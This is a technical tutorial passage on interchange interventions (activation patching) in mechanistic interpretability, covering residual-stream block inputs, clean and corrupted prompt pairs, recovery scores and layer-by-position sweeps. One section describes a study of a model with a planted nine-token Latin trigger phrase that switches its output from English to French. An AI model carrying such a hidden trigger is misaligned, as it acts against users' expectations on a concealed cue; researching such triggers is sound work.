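# Interchange interventions on residual-stream block inputs: finding where a neural network carries a computed feature

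## Blocks, the residual stream and swapping states between runs

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a trained neural network on one input and, partway through, replaces one of its internal states with the state the same network had at the same place on a different input. The rest of the run proceeds as usual. If the output moves towards what the other input would have given, the swapped-in state carried information that the network used in the rest of the run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use these swaps mostly on language models, often to find the layer and the input word at which the network holds the information that decides its answer.

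### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. It first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the token at each position, then updates these vectors layer by layer. A model that predicts the next token does so from the vector at the last position.

Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream at a position equals the token's embedding plus the output of every earlier layer at that position. Information that one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

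Each layer of the network is a block, which usually has two parts. The first, the sequence mixer, moves information between positions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the mixer is attention; other architectures use a convolution or a recurrent state. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), works on each position separately. In a "pre-norm" block, each part rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size, computes from that copy, and adds its result to the unscaled stream. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) built and compared seven architectures on this plan, except that Mamba, a recurrent design, has no MLP.

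Count layers from 0, and write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ that block $\ell$ receives. The block then computes

$$u_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{mix}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_1^{\ell}), \dots, \mathrm{norm}(x_i^{\ell})\big)$$

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = u_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{norm}(u_i^{\ell})\big)$$

The mixer at position $i$ uses only positions up to and including $i$, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The MLP uses only position $i$. Information about one token can therefore reach another token's vector only through the mixer, which is why it makes sense to swap states one position at a time.

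The block input $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ before block $\ell$ normalises it. At layer 0 it is the embedding, with position information if the network adds any there. At layer 1 it is the embedding plus whatever layer 0's mixer and MLP have added at that position. The output of block 0 and the input of block 1 are the same vector, though software often has a label for each. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the library that Arora and colleagues used for their swaps, provides both labels.

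Overwriting a block input replaces everything the residual stream holds at that position, including the token's identity. The new value enters the block's own mixer and MLP, and the residual addition also carries it to every later block. Overwriting only the mixer's output would change one term in that addition and leave the others unchanged.

### Overwriting one state with another

Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the input on which the network is running (the base), $\mathbf{s}$ a second, counterfactual input (the source), and $f$ a component whose output the experimenter can record and overwrite. An ordinary run on $\mathbf{b}$ computes $f(\mathbf{b})$ on the way to its output $p(\mathbf{b})$. The interchange intervention computes

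$$p_{f \leftarrow f(\mathbf{s})}(\mathbf{b}),$$

the output on $\mathbf{b}$ with $f(\mathbf{b})$ replaced by $f(\mathbf{s})$. In practice this takes two runs. The experimenter runs the network on $\mathbf{s}$ and stores $f(\mathbf{s})$, then runs it on $\mathbf{b}$ and puts the stored state in place as soon as $f(\mathbf{b})$ appears. The weights stay as they were, and every later state follows from the altered one by normal computation.

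The site of a swap is the layer, position and component where it happens. For block inputs the component is fixed, so a two-layer network on a nine-token input has eighteen possible sites. The two inputs normally have the same number of tokens, so that position 4 in one corresponds to position 4 in the other.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the logic with a network that adds three digits. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the subtotal at some location, and then adds $z$. The network outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6). We then copy the state at that location from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which differs from the normal output for either input. An output of 6 would mean that the location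 does not matter here, and 15 would mean that it carries the whole sum. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a full formal treatment of causal abstraction, the theory of when a network's internals match a simpler algorithm in this way.

An older way to look for a subtotal, which takes less computation, is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the network's internal states. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its three hidden units hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, and the output depends only on the second. On (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe for $x+y$ will score perfectly on the first unit, but replacing that unit's value with the 9 it holds on (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6. Replacing the second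 unit's value with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 15, changes the output to 15.

Probes on trained language models tend to succeed nearly everywhere, so they are poor guides to location. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) searched BERT, an early transformer, for information about which of two words is more general. Their probes could read this at 34 of the 36 internal locations they tried. Wu and colleagues compared probes with interventions directly on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model that had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. A linear probe recovered the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but interventions changed the pronoun at far fewer sites. These interventions swapped a single trained direction rather than whole vectors, so the exact contrast depends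 partly on that method. Still, we would expect this pattern if much of what a probe can read plays no part in the answer.

### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

Most experiments that look for where a network carries a feature use three runs to do the swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains these runs with a prompt about capital cities.

- **Clean run.** The network processes "The capital of France is" and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves its internal states.
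- **Corrupted run.** The network processes "The capital of Germany is". One decisive detail has changed, and the answer is now "Berlin".
- **Restored run.** The network processes the Germany prompt again, with one state from the clean run copied in.

Researchers commonly use a recovery score to measure how far the restored run moves back towards "Paris". The score is the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the copied state closes. In the symbols above, the corrupted prompt is the base $\mathbf{b}$ and the clean prompt is the source $\mathbf{s}$. The word "corrupted" is slightly misleading, because the Germany prompt has nothing wrong with it and only lacks the detail that the clean answer depends on.

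Two sites in this example have predictable results. At layer 0, the block input over "Germany" is the only one that differs between the prompts, so restoring it makes the corrupted run identical to the clean run. Restoring the layer 0 block input over "is" does nothing, because both prompts have the same vector there. The network takes its prediction from the position of "is", so information about the country has to reach that position somewhere between the first layer and the last. Restoring the block input at one layer and one position at a time is a way to find out where that information travels.

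The method has several origins, close together in time. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted theirs from causal mediation analysis, which is used in medical statistics to separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, such as the aspirin a patient takes for a side effect. They studied gender bias, with neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) as the intermediate steps. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13. To measure how much of that change runs through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is an interchange intervention, although they didn't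 call it that. In the small version of GPT-2, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as swapping all of them.

The name comes from Geiger, Richardson and Potts, who in the same year swapped vectors between pairs of BERT inputs to test whether the model follows a particular algorithm for entailment and negation. They ran about seven million swaps at their most promising location. The largest group on which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts contained 98 of the dataset's 2,678 examples, which fits the word "partially" in their title. The 2021 paper with the adding network turned the technique into a general method.

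Many people first met the three runs as causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues took a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle", and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 over the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure, including the noise, to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

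Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, activation patching, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for the same technique or variants of it. "Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" are the general terms. Copying clean states into a corrupted run is restoration, which many papers call denoising even when the corruption involved no noise. Copying corrupted states into a clean run, to see what breaks the answer, is reverse patching, or noising. "Resample ablation" usually means this too. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for Meng and colleagues' noise procedure and others use it for any restoration. They also call the base the "destination", and warn that "source" and "destination" here are unrelated to the same words in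 descriptions of attention.

### Associative recall and induction

Capitals and landmarks depend on facts that a model picked up in training. To study how a network moves information around within its input, researchers often use associative recall, an artificial task in which the input contains everything the network needs. The input lists pairs, each a key followed by its value, then repeats one of the keys. The network has to produce the matching value. Arora and colleagues give this example:

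A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The first C is the key token, the 3 after it is the value token, and the final C is the query token. All pairings are equally likely, so memorising them in training does not help. Changing the key token, say to B, corrupts the prompt and gives "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C". The 3 is still there, but it no longer follows a C, so the network can do little better than guess. A restored run processes this corrupted prompt with a clean vector replacing the one at the key, value or query token.

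Attention has its own keys, values and queries, which are distinct from those in the task. An attention layer computes three vectors from the block input at each position. The query vector encodes what the position is to be matched with, the key vector encodes what it can be matched on, and the value vector encodes what it passes on if the match succeeds. The better one position's query vector fits another position's key vector, the more it receives of that other position's value vector. Every token gets all three vectors, so a value token, for example, also has a key vector. A convolution has none of these vectors, though its task still has key tokens. Meng and colleagues use the terms in a third sense, treating an MLP as a memory of keys and values, and note in a footnote that these are unrelated to the ones in attention. It is safest to put "token" or "vector" after the word every time.

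The distinction matters at once, because the best-known solution to associative recall mixes the two. That solution is induction, and in a two-layer attention network it works like this:

1. In layer 0, attention copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream over the value token 3 now contains "3" and also "the token before me was C".
2. In layer 1, the query vector over the final C looks for a match with C. The key vector that fits best is the one over the value token, because of what layer 0 stored there.
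3. The value vector at that position carries "3" to the final position, and the network outputs it.

So the key vector that matches C sits over the value token, one place to the right of the key token. Elhage and colleagues regard this one-position shift as the central trick. They found heads that perform the matching step, which they named induction heads, in two-layer attention-only networks but not in one-layer ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later defined an induction head purely by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of that token coming next. They suggest that these heads account for most of language models' ability to learn from context, but their evidence is causal for small models and mainly correlational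 for large ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, described a second set of heads that work alongside these and copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens.

A network can satisfy the behavioural definition without storing anything at the value token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes an alternative in which layer 0 finds the earlier C and writes its position into the residual stream at the query token, the final C. Layer 1 then uses that position as a pointer to attend to the token just after the earlier C. Another alternative is direct retrieval, in which the association between C and 3 first appears at the query token, and no intermediate token is seen to carry it from one block to the next.

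All of these routes produce the answer 3, so we cannot distinguish them by measuring accuracy. They differ in what the vector at the value token contains at the input of block 1. In the three-step version of induction, that vector contains information about C, so copying its clean version into the corrupted run should restore the answer 3. In the other two, copying it should make no difference.

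## Choosing the clean input, the corrupted input and the score

The clean and corrupted recall prompts differ in one token, the first C, which limits what the experiment can show. Restoring a block input amounts to adding $x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corr}}$ to the corrupted vector, so anything the two vectors share cancels. For example, the network may also encode, at the same position, that the text is a list of letters and digits. It would do so in both runs, so restoring block inputs between these two prompts can't reveal it.

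Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", to show how the choice of inputs determines what a swap locates. Swapping states with "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark. Swapping with an Italian version of the sentence locates where the network stores the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Swapping between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates the choice of which attribute to recall.

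### What each corruption traces

A sentence about two people allows finer comparisons. "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should continue with "Mary", because John is giving the milk. This task is called indirect object identification. The sentences in each pair in the table differ only in their names. The pair that keeps "Mary" as the answer is adapted from a corruption in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The other pairs come from Heimersheim and Nanda.

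| Names in the corrupted prompt | Its answer | What a restoration traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | the name of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | the name and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | the name, with the position held fixed |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | the position, with the name held fixed |
| John and Mary … Alice | none | whether a name repeats at all |
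| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | everything about the names that the task depends on |

Suppose that at some site the network stores its answer as a position, "the second name", and looks up the name later. In the corrupted run on "John and Mary … Mary", that site holds "the first name", so restoring the clean state brings back the answer "Mary". In the run on "Mary and John … Mary", the site holds "the second name", as it does in the clean run, so restoring it changes nothing. A researcher who tried only this second pair would wrongly conclude that the site plays no part.

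In the pair with "Mary and John … John", both prompts have the answer Mary, so there is no lost answer to restore. Copying "the second name" into the corrupted run should make the network answer John, which neither prompt produces by itself. That answer would be the same kind of evidence as the 12 in the adding network.

The choice also matters in a real model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the outputs of single attention heads in GPT-2 small on 500 such sentences. Earlier work had identified three "name movers", which copy a name to the final position, and four "S-inhibition" heads, which largely determine which name the name movers copy. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second John with Mary, restoration found three of the four S-inhibition heads but missed at least two of the three name movers. When they instead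 replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones and scored the results by logit difference (defined below), restoration found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. They suggest that the first corruption traces which name is the indirect object, or its position, while the second traces the names themselves.

Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For instance, if the corrupted prompt contains a random name, the network's task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. It helps to start with narrow changes, each isolating one property, and to try several before deciding that a site is irrelevant.

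### Building a usable pair

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Datta, Marreddy and colleagues built their pairs from a letter-counting prompt. The clean prompt is "The number of a's in apple is", with the answer 1. To corrupt it, they changed the word ("ada", answer 2), the letter ("p's", also 2), or both. Changing only the word traces the spelling, changing only the letter traces the letter to be counted, and changing both mixes the two.

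Changing only one span of text also gives the researcher a known starting point for following the information. When a single token differs, as in the France and Germany prompts, restoring it at layer 0 fully recovers the clean run. If the prompts differ in two separate places, restoring only one of them at layer 0 cannot recover the clean run, and a weak result at one site may only mean that the other place is still corrupted. Some behaviours do not allow pairs that differ in one span. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers engineered tasks like indirect object identification to permit such pairs, and that general language behaviour may not. For instance, swapping the order of two sentences changes the tokens at many positions.

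The two prompts also have to line up token by token. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can generate corrupted prompts by replacing a name with another of the same type, which usually keeps the number of tokens the same, and it filters out pairs that don't line up. Matching the number of words doesn't guarantee alignment, because models split text into tokens differently, so a pair that aligns in one model may not align in another.

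Answers should also be single tokens. Mueller and colleagues checked this for every name in every model they tested. This is harder with numbers. In their arithmetic task, Llama and GPT-2 treat the numeric answers as single tokens, while Qwen and Gemma split them into digits. Where answers span several tokens, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first. That works only if the first tokens differ, so it fails when a model that splits numbers into digits must choose between 91 and 97.

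The network must also be able to do the task. It should give the right answer on the clean prompt and a different answer on the corrupted one. Ideally the different answer is the correct one for the corrupted prompt, which has to be checked separately. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered every multiple-choice question correctly when the options were labelled A to D, but its accuracy fell to 52% when the labels were random letters. A corrupted run on such a prompt may reflect a failure to do the task as much as a different answer. Researchers normally discard pairs the network gets wrong, but the results then describe only the cases in which it succeeds.

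A model that can't count may still guess the right answer. The models that Datta and colleagues tested scored close to 33% on counts of one, two or three, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. A model that does this completes "The number of a's in apple is" correctly without counting. The corrupted prompt with "ada" reveals the failure, because a model that always answers "1" favours the clean answer just as much in the corrupted run.

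Guessing also raises the corrupted baseline. The recall prompt "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C" contains four values, so a network that picks one at random still outputs 3 a quarter of the time, and a restored run with 25% accuracy has recovered nothing. We could avoid this by swapping two keys in the clean prompt to get "A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C". This corrupted prompt has a definite answer, 9, so a network that solves the task will almost never output 3. However, the swap changes two tokens instead of one.

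### Replacing a token or adding noise

Adding noise to the embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids most of this work, and the positions line up automatically. But noise produces vectors that did not occur in training, so the corrupted run may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare adding noise to token embeddings with replacing tokens, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. For replacement, they swapped the key tokens for similar ones of equal length, such as one landmark for another. To study factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but had no obvious peak with replacement. Across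 window sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times higher than those with replacement.

Noise does not always exaggerate the peaks. For arithmetic in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave sharper peaks than adding noise for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication.

The sentences about John and Mary showed more clearly what noise does inside the network. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Replacing the second John with Mary preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Noise on the same token split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 after replacement but 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing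 the information. They recommended replacement wherever a suitable token exists, though they did not call the noise results illusory.

The two corruptions may disagree partly because they trace different information. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" removes everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while replacing it with "The Colosseum" changes only which landmark it is. We should therefore not expect their peaks to match, even if the noise did no damage.

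Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few researchers still used noise. One reason is that its strength is hard to set. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues chose, the model can recover the right answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, again at three standard deviations, in models that route each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is closer to today's usual practice. It uses 160 prompt pairs and restores block inputs across all 36 layers of a Qwen3 model.

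*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of corrupting the input to an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. The researchers corrupted this phrase either with noise or with common English words such as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the last position. Recovery under the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with words.

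Their explanation is that the last position holds only part of the signal at layer 3, and attention in later layers still has to gather the rest from the other positions of the phrase. Noise disrupts those positions so much that the later heads cannot work normally. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noised model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern holds regardless of the choice of corruption. But the methods give different answers about when information first reaches the last position, so early-layer results are worth repeating with a second corruption.

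### Measuring the answer

The network's last step assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Write $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}}$$

Let $a$ be the answer to the clean prompt and $b$ the answer to the corrupted one. Most experiments use one of these measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of prompts on which $a$ has the highest logit.
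- **Answer probability** is $P(a)$.
- **Logit difference** is $z_a - z_b$.

The same $a$ and $b$ apply to all three runs, so with a good pair the logit difference is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run. The logit difference equals $\log P(a) - \log P(b)$ because the softmax denominator cancels, so the log-probability score in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) is the same quantity. When there are many wrong answers, researchers often subtract their average logit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, compares one level of stated confidence with the mean of the nine others.

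Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda. It doesn't change when something raises both answers' logits equally. A head that makes every name more likely would increase the probability of "Mary" without helping the network choose Mary over John. Logits are also a linear function of the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation, so a component can add 2 to a logit fairly directly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same addition can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit started.

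Accuracy is a coarse measure of a component's contribution because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If five components each contribute a fifth of what the network needs, restoring any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged. Restoring a component that contributes little may still correct the answer on a prompt close to the threshold, making that component appear responsible for the whole effect.

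### The recovery score

The recovery score puts any of these measures, written $m$, on a common scale:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The recovery score is 0 if a restoration has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean score. Values in between depend on the measure. Suppose only two answers are possible, so that $P(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_a - z_b)})$, and that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The table gives the recovery score for several restored runs.

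| Restored logit difference | $P(a)$ | $R$ from logits | $R$ from probability | $R$ from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | tie |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.75 | 0.895 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A site that brings the logit difference to 2 recovers three times as much in logits as a site that brings it to −2, and about eight and a half times as much in probability. In accuracy, the first site recovers everything and the second recovers nothing. On a plot of many sites, probability will make the strong ones stand out and the weak ones almost disappear. None of these scores is wrong, but a claim that a feature is "concentrated" at one site may depend heavily on the choice of score.

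Probability also can't fall below zero, which makes components that work against the right answer hard to detect. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the John and Mary task. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second John, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a component could lower it by at most that much. Under their detection rule, they found only one of the two heads when scoring by probability, but both when scoring by logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and they found neither head when scoring by probability.

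The logit difference can also make a restoration that merely damages the network look like a partial recovery. If the damage makes the two answers' logits equal, the logit difference rises from −4 to 0 and the recovery score is 0.5 (middle row of the table), even though the restoration carries no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two answers separately, since a real recovery should raise the clean answer as well as lower the wrong one. *Temporal Preference Concepts* reports both log-probabilities alongside the logit difference for each restoration. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) also checks whether probability has shifted to unrelated answers.

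The score can fall below 0 or above 1. A score above 1 means the restored run favours the clean answer over the corrupted one more strongly than the clean run does. This can happen when the restoration brings back components that promote the clean answer but not others that normally suppress it. A score below 0 means the restoration moved the network further from the clean answer than it was in the corrupted run.

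Researchers disagree about how to interpret negative scores. Datta and colleagues take them as a sign that a component suppresses the right answer. Kulumba and colleagues found scores between −5% and −20% when they restored single MLP outputs in most layers of the French-trigger model. They reject the suppression reading and attribute the scores to a mismatch between the restored output, which came from a clean context, and the rest of the network, which was still processing a corrupted one. A negative score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

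The most serious failure occurs when the denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, is close to zero. If the clean logit difference is 0.1 and the corrupted one is 0, a restored value of 0.3 gives a score of 3 for a change too small to matter. One such pair can also distort an average. If a second pair has a gap of 8 and restoration closes 4 of it, the individual scores are 3 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.75. Dividing the total recovery by the total gap describes the two pairs far better, giving 4.3/8.1, or about 0.53.

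A common remedy is to drop pairs with small gaps before restoring anything. Datta and colleagues required a clean logit difference above 0 and a gap of more than 0.5 between the clean and corrupted runs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) kept 229 of 256 pairs in one task after a similar filter. Kulumba and colleagues plotted plain logit differences instead where the gap was small by design, as in a control experiment with the Latin phrase scrambled.

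A score based on ranks avoids the division. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) used one in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* to study models that judge whether two texts share an author. Some of these models give very similar scores to right and wrong matches. They measured how often the restored run still ranked the right text above the wrong one. Chance on this measure is 0.5 rather than 0, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

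Even with a large gap, the score depends on the corrupted baseline. In the French-trigger model, the median logit difference between French and English was about 5.5 with the phrase intact, −0.9 with noise added and −2.4 with English words in its place. The same restored logit difference of 2 would score 0.45 against the noise baseline and 0.56 against the replacement baseline. Recovery scores from different corruptions are therefore hard to compare unless the clean and corrupted values are also reported.

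## Restoring block inputs by layer and position, and reading the result

A sweep restores the block inputs one at a time and records a recovery score for each. On a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each position, the scores show where a single clean vector is enough to bring back the clean answer. For one pair of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt. Save the block input $x_i^{\ell}$ at every layer $\ell$ and position $i$, along with the clean score.
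2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the corrupted score.
3. Pick one layer $\ell$ and one position $i$. Run the corrupted prompt again up to block $\ell$, then overwrite the vector at position $i$ with the saved clean one. Leave the other positions as they are.
4. Let block $\ell$ and all later blocks run normally, and compute the recovery score from the output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and position.

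TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, does this with one general function. The user supplies the corrupted tokens, the saved clean states, the score and a "patch setter". The patch setter is a few lines of code that copy the chosen part of the clean state into the corrupted run. With a different patch setter, the same function sweeps over attention heads, or over their query, key or value vectors.

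Researchers then average over many pairs. Each prompt can serve once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, if the task allows it. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that averaging over both directions cancels a fixed bias in GPT-2 small, which favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the total difference on a typical prompt.

### Comparing one boundary with the next

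Boundary $\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, so block $\ell$ lies between boundaries $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. In a network with $L$ blocks, boundary $L$ is the residual stream after the last block.

Suppose that restoring position $p$ fails at boundary $\ell$ but succeeds at boundary $\ell+1$. Then block $\ell$ brought the missing information to $p$. To see why, consider what block $\ell$ computes at $p$ after the failed restoration:

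$$\tilde{u}_p = x_p^{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{mix}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_1^{\text{corr}}), \dots, \mathrm{norm}(x_{p-1}^{\text{corr}}), \mathrm{norm}(x_p^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

In the clean run, every vector in the same sum is clean. The MLP that follows works on position $p$ alone, so if the vector at $p$ differs from the clean one at boundary $\ell+1$, the difference comes from what the mixer read at other positions. The MLP may turn what arrives into a form that later blocks can use, but it cannot read other positions.

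The opposite change locates the block that reads a feature. If restoring $p$ succeeds at boundary $\ell$ but fails at boundary $\ell+1$, some later position must read the feature from $p$ during block $\ell$, so restoring the clean vector at boundary $\ell+1$ is too late. When a feature moves from one position to another within a single block, restoring the first position stops working and restoring the second starts working between the same two rows of the grid.

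Scores in trained networks often rise over several blocks instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The difference between adjacent rows shows how much each block added to the recovery available at that position.

### A two-block recall network by hand

Take the recall prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and its corrupted version "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C", and suppose that a two-block network solves the task by the three-step version of induction. The vectors then hold the following information, where "after C" means that block 0 has recorded C as the previous token:

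| Boundary | Position | Clean run | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | key token | C | B |
| 0 | value token | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | query token | C | C |
| 1 | key token | C, after 2 | B, after 2 |
| 1 | value token | 3, after C | 3, after B |
| 1 | query token | C, after 1 | C, after 1 |
| 2 | query token | C, after 1, answer 3 | C, after 1, no match |

At boundary 0, restoring the key token turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the answer 3 returns. The value and query tokens have the same vectors in both runs, so restoring them changes nothing.

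At boundary 1, restoring the key token brings back C, but block 0 has already marked the 3 as "after B". Block 1 searches for "after C" and finds no match, so its answer is no better than a guess. Restoring the value token supplies "3, after C", which brings back the correct answer. The query token still has the same vector in both runs.

At boundary 2, the network reads its prediction from the query token, so only restoring that position recovers the answer. The position that gives recovery has moved from the key token to the value token and then to the query token. By the rule for comparing boundaries, block 0 brought information about C to the value token, and block 1 brought the answer to the query token.

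Other mechanisms give a different path. The table shows which position restores the answer at each boundary.

| Boundary | Induction | Direct retrieval in block 0 | Direct retrieval in block 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | key token | key token | key token |
| 1 | value token | query token | key token |
| 2 | query token | query token | query token |

If block 0 does the whole retrieval, its mixer finds the earlier C and carries the 3 to the query token in one step. If block 1 does the retrieval, the information about C is still at the key token at boundary 1. The three mechanisms differ only in the middle row, where trained networks of different architectures also differ.

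Two mechanisms can also produce the same table. In the pointer mechanism described earlier, the query token at boundary 1 holds only the position of the earlier C. Restoring it there brings back the answer, as it does when block 0 retrieves the answer directly. We could distinguish them by also changing the value in the corrupted prompt, making it "A 2 B 7 F 9 D 1 C". Restoring the clean query vector then gives 3 if the vector already contains the answer. If it contains a pointer, the network looks up the token after the key and outputs 7.

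### Results that follow from construction

Once a run reaches boundary $\ell$, everything that happens later depends only on the vectors at that boundary. We can therefore write the output as a function $G_\ell$ of all of them:

$$\text{output} = G_\ell(x_1^{\ell}, \dots, x_T^{\ell})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. If we restore every position at one boundary, $G_\ell$ receives exactly what it received in the clean run and must return the clean output. This holds at every layer, however the network works.

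Restoring a single position must also succeed in two cases. The first is restoring the only changed token at boundary 0, as in the France and Germany example. The second is restoring the last position at boundary $L$, because the network computes its prediction from that vector.

Many other restorations cannot change the prediction. Positions before the changed token have the same vectors in both runs at every layer, and so do all unchanged tokens at boundary 0. At boundary $L$, only the last position can affect the prediction.

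The two-block recall example has nine positions and three boundaries, so there are 27 possible restorations. The results are fixed by construction for all 18 restorations at boundaries 0 and 2, and for the first two positions at boundary 1. We can learn about the network only from the other seven.

Swapping every position at once can therefore give an impressive result that means little. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They recorded its internal states during one task, then copied them in during a different task, at every time step and at all 50 positions that produce motor commands in layers 16 and 17. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

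Grant and colleagues conclude that these states hold a motor program tied to fixed coordinates. But overwriting late states at every position that produces a command comes close to copying the commands themselves, which would repeat the old path whatever the states represent. The experiment's design did not strictly guarantee the result, because the image and the instruction could still affect the network through other positions. Still, swapping fewer positions, or an earlier layer, would be a stronger test.

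### Two sweeps on names

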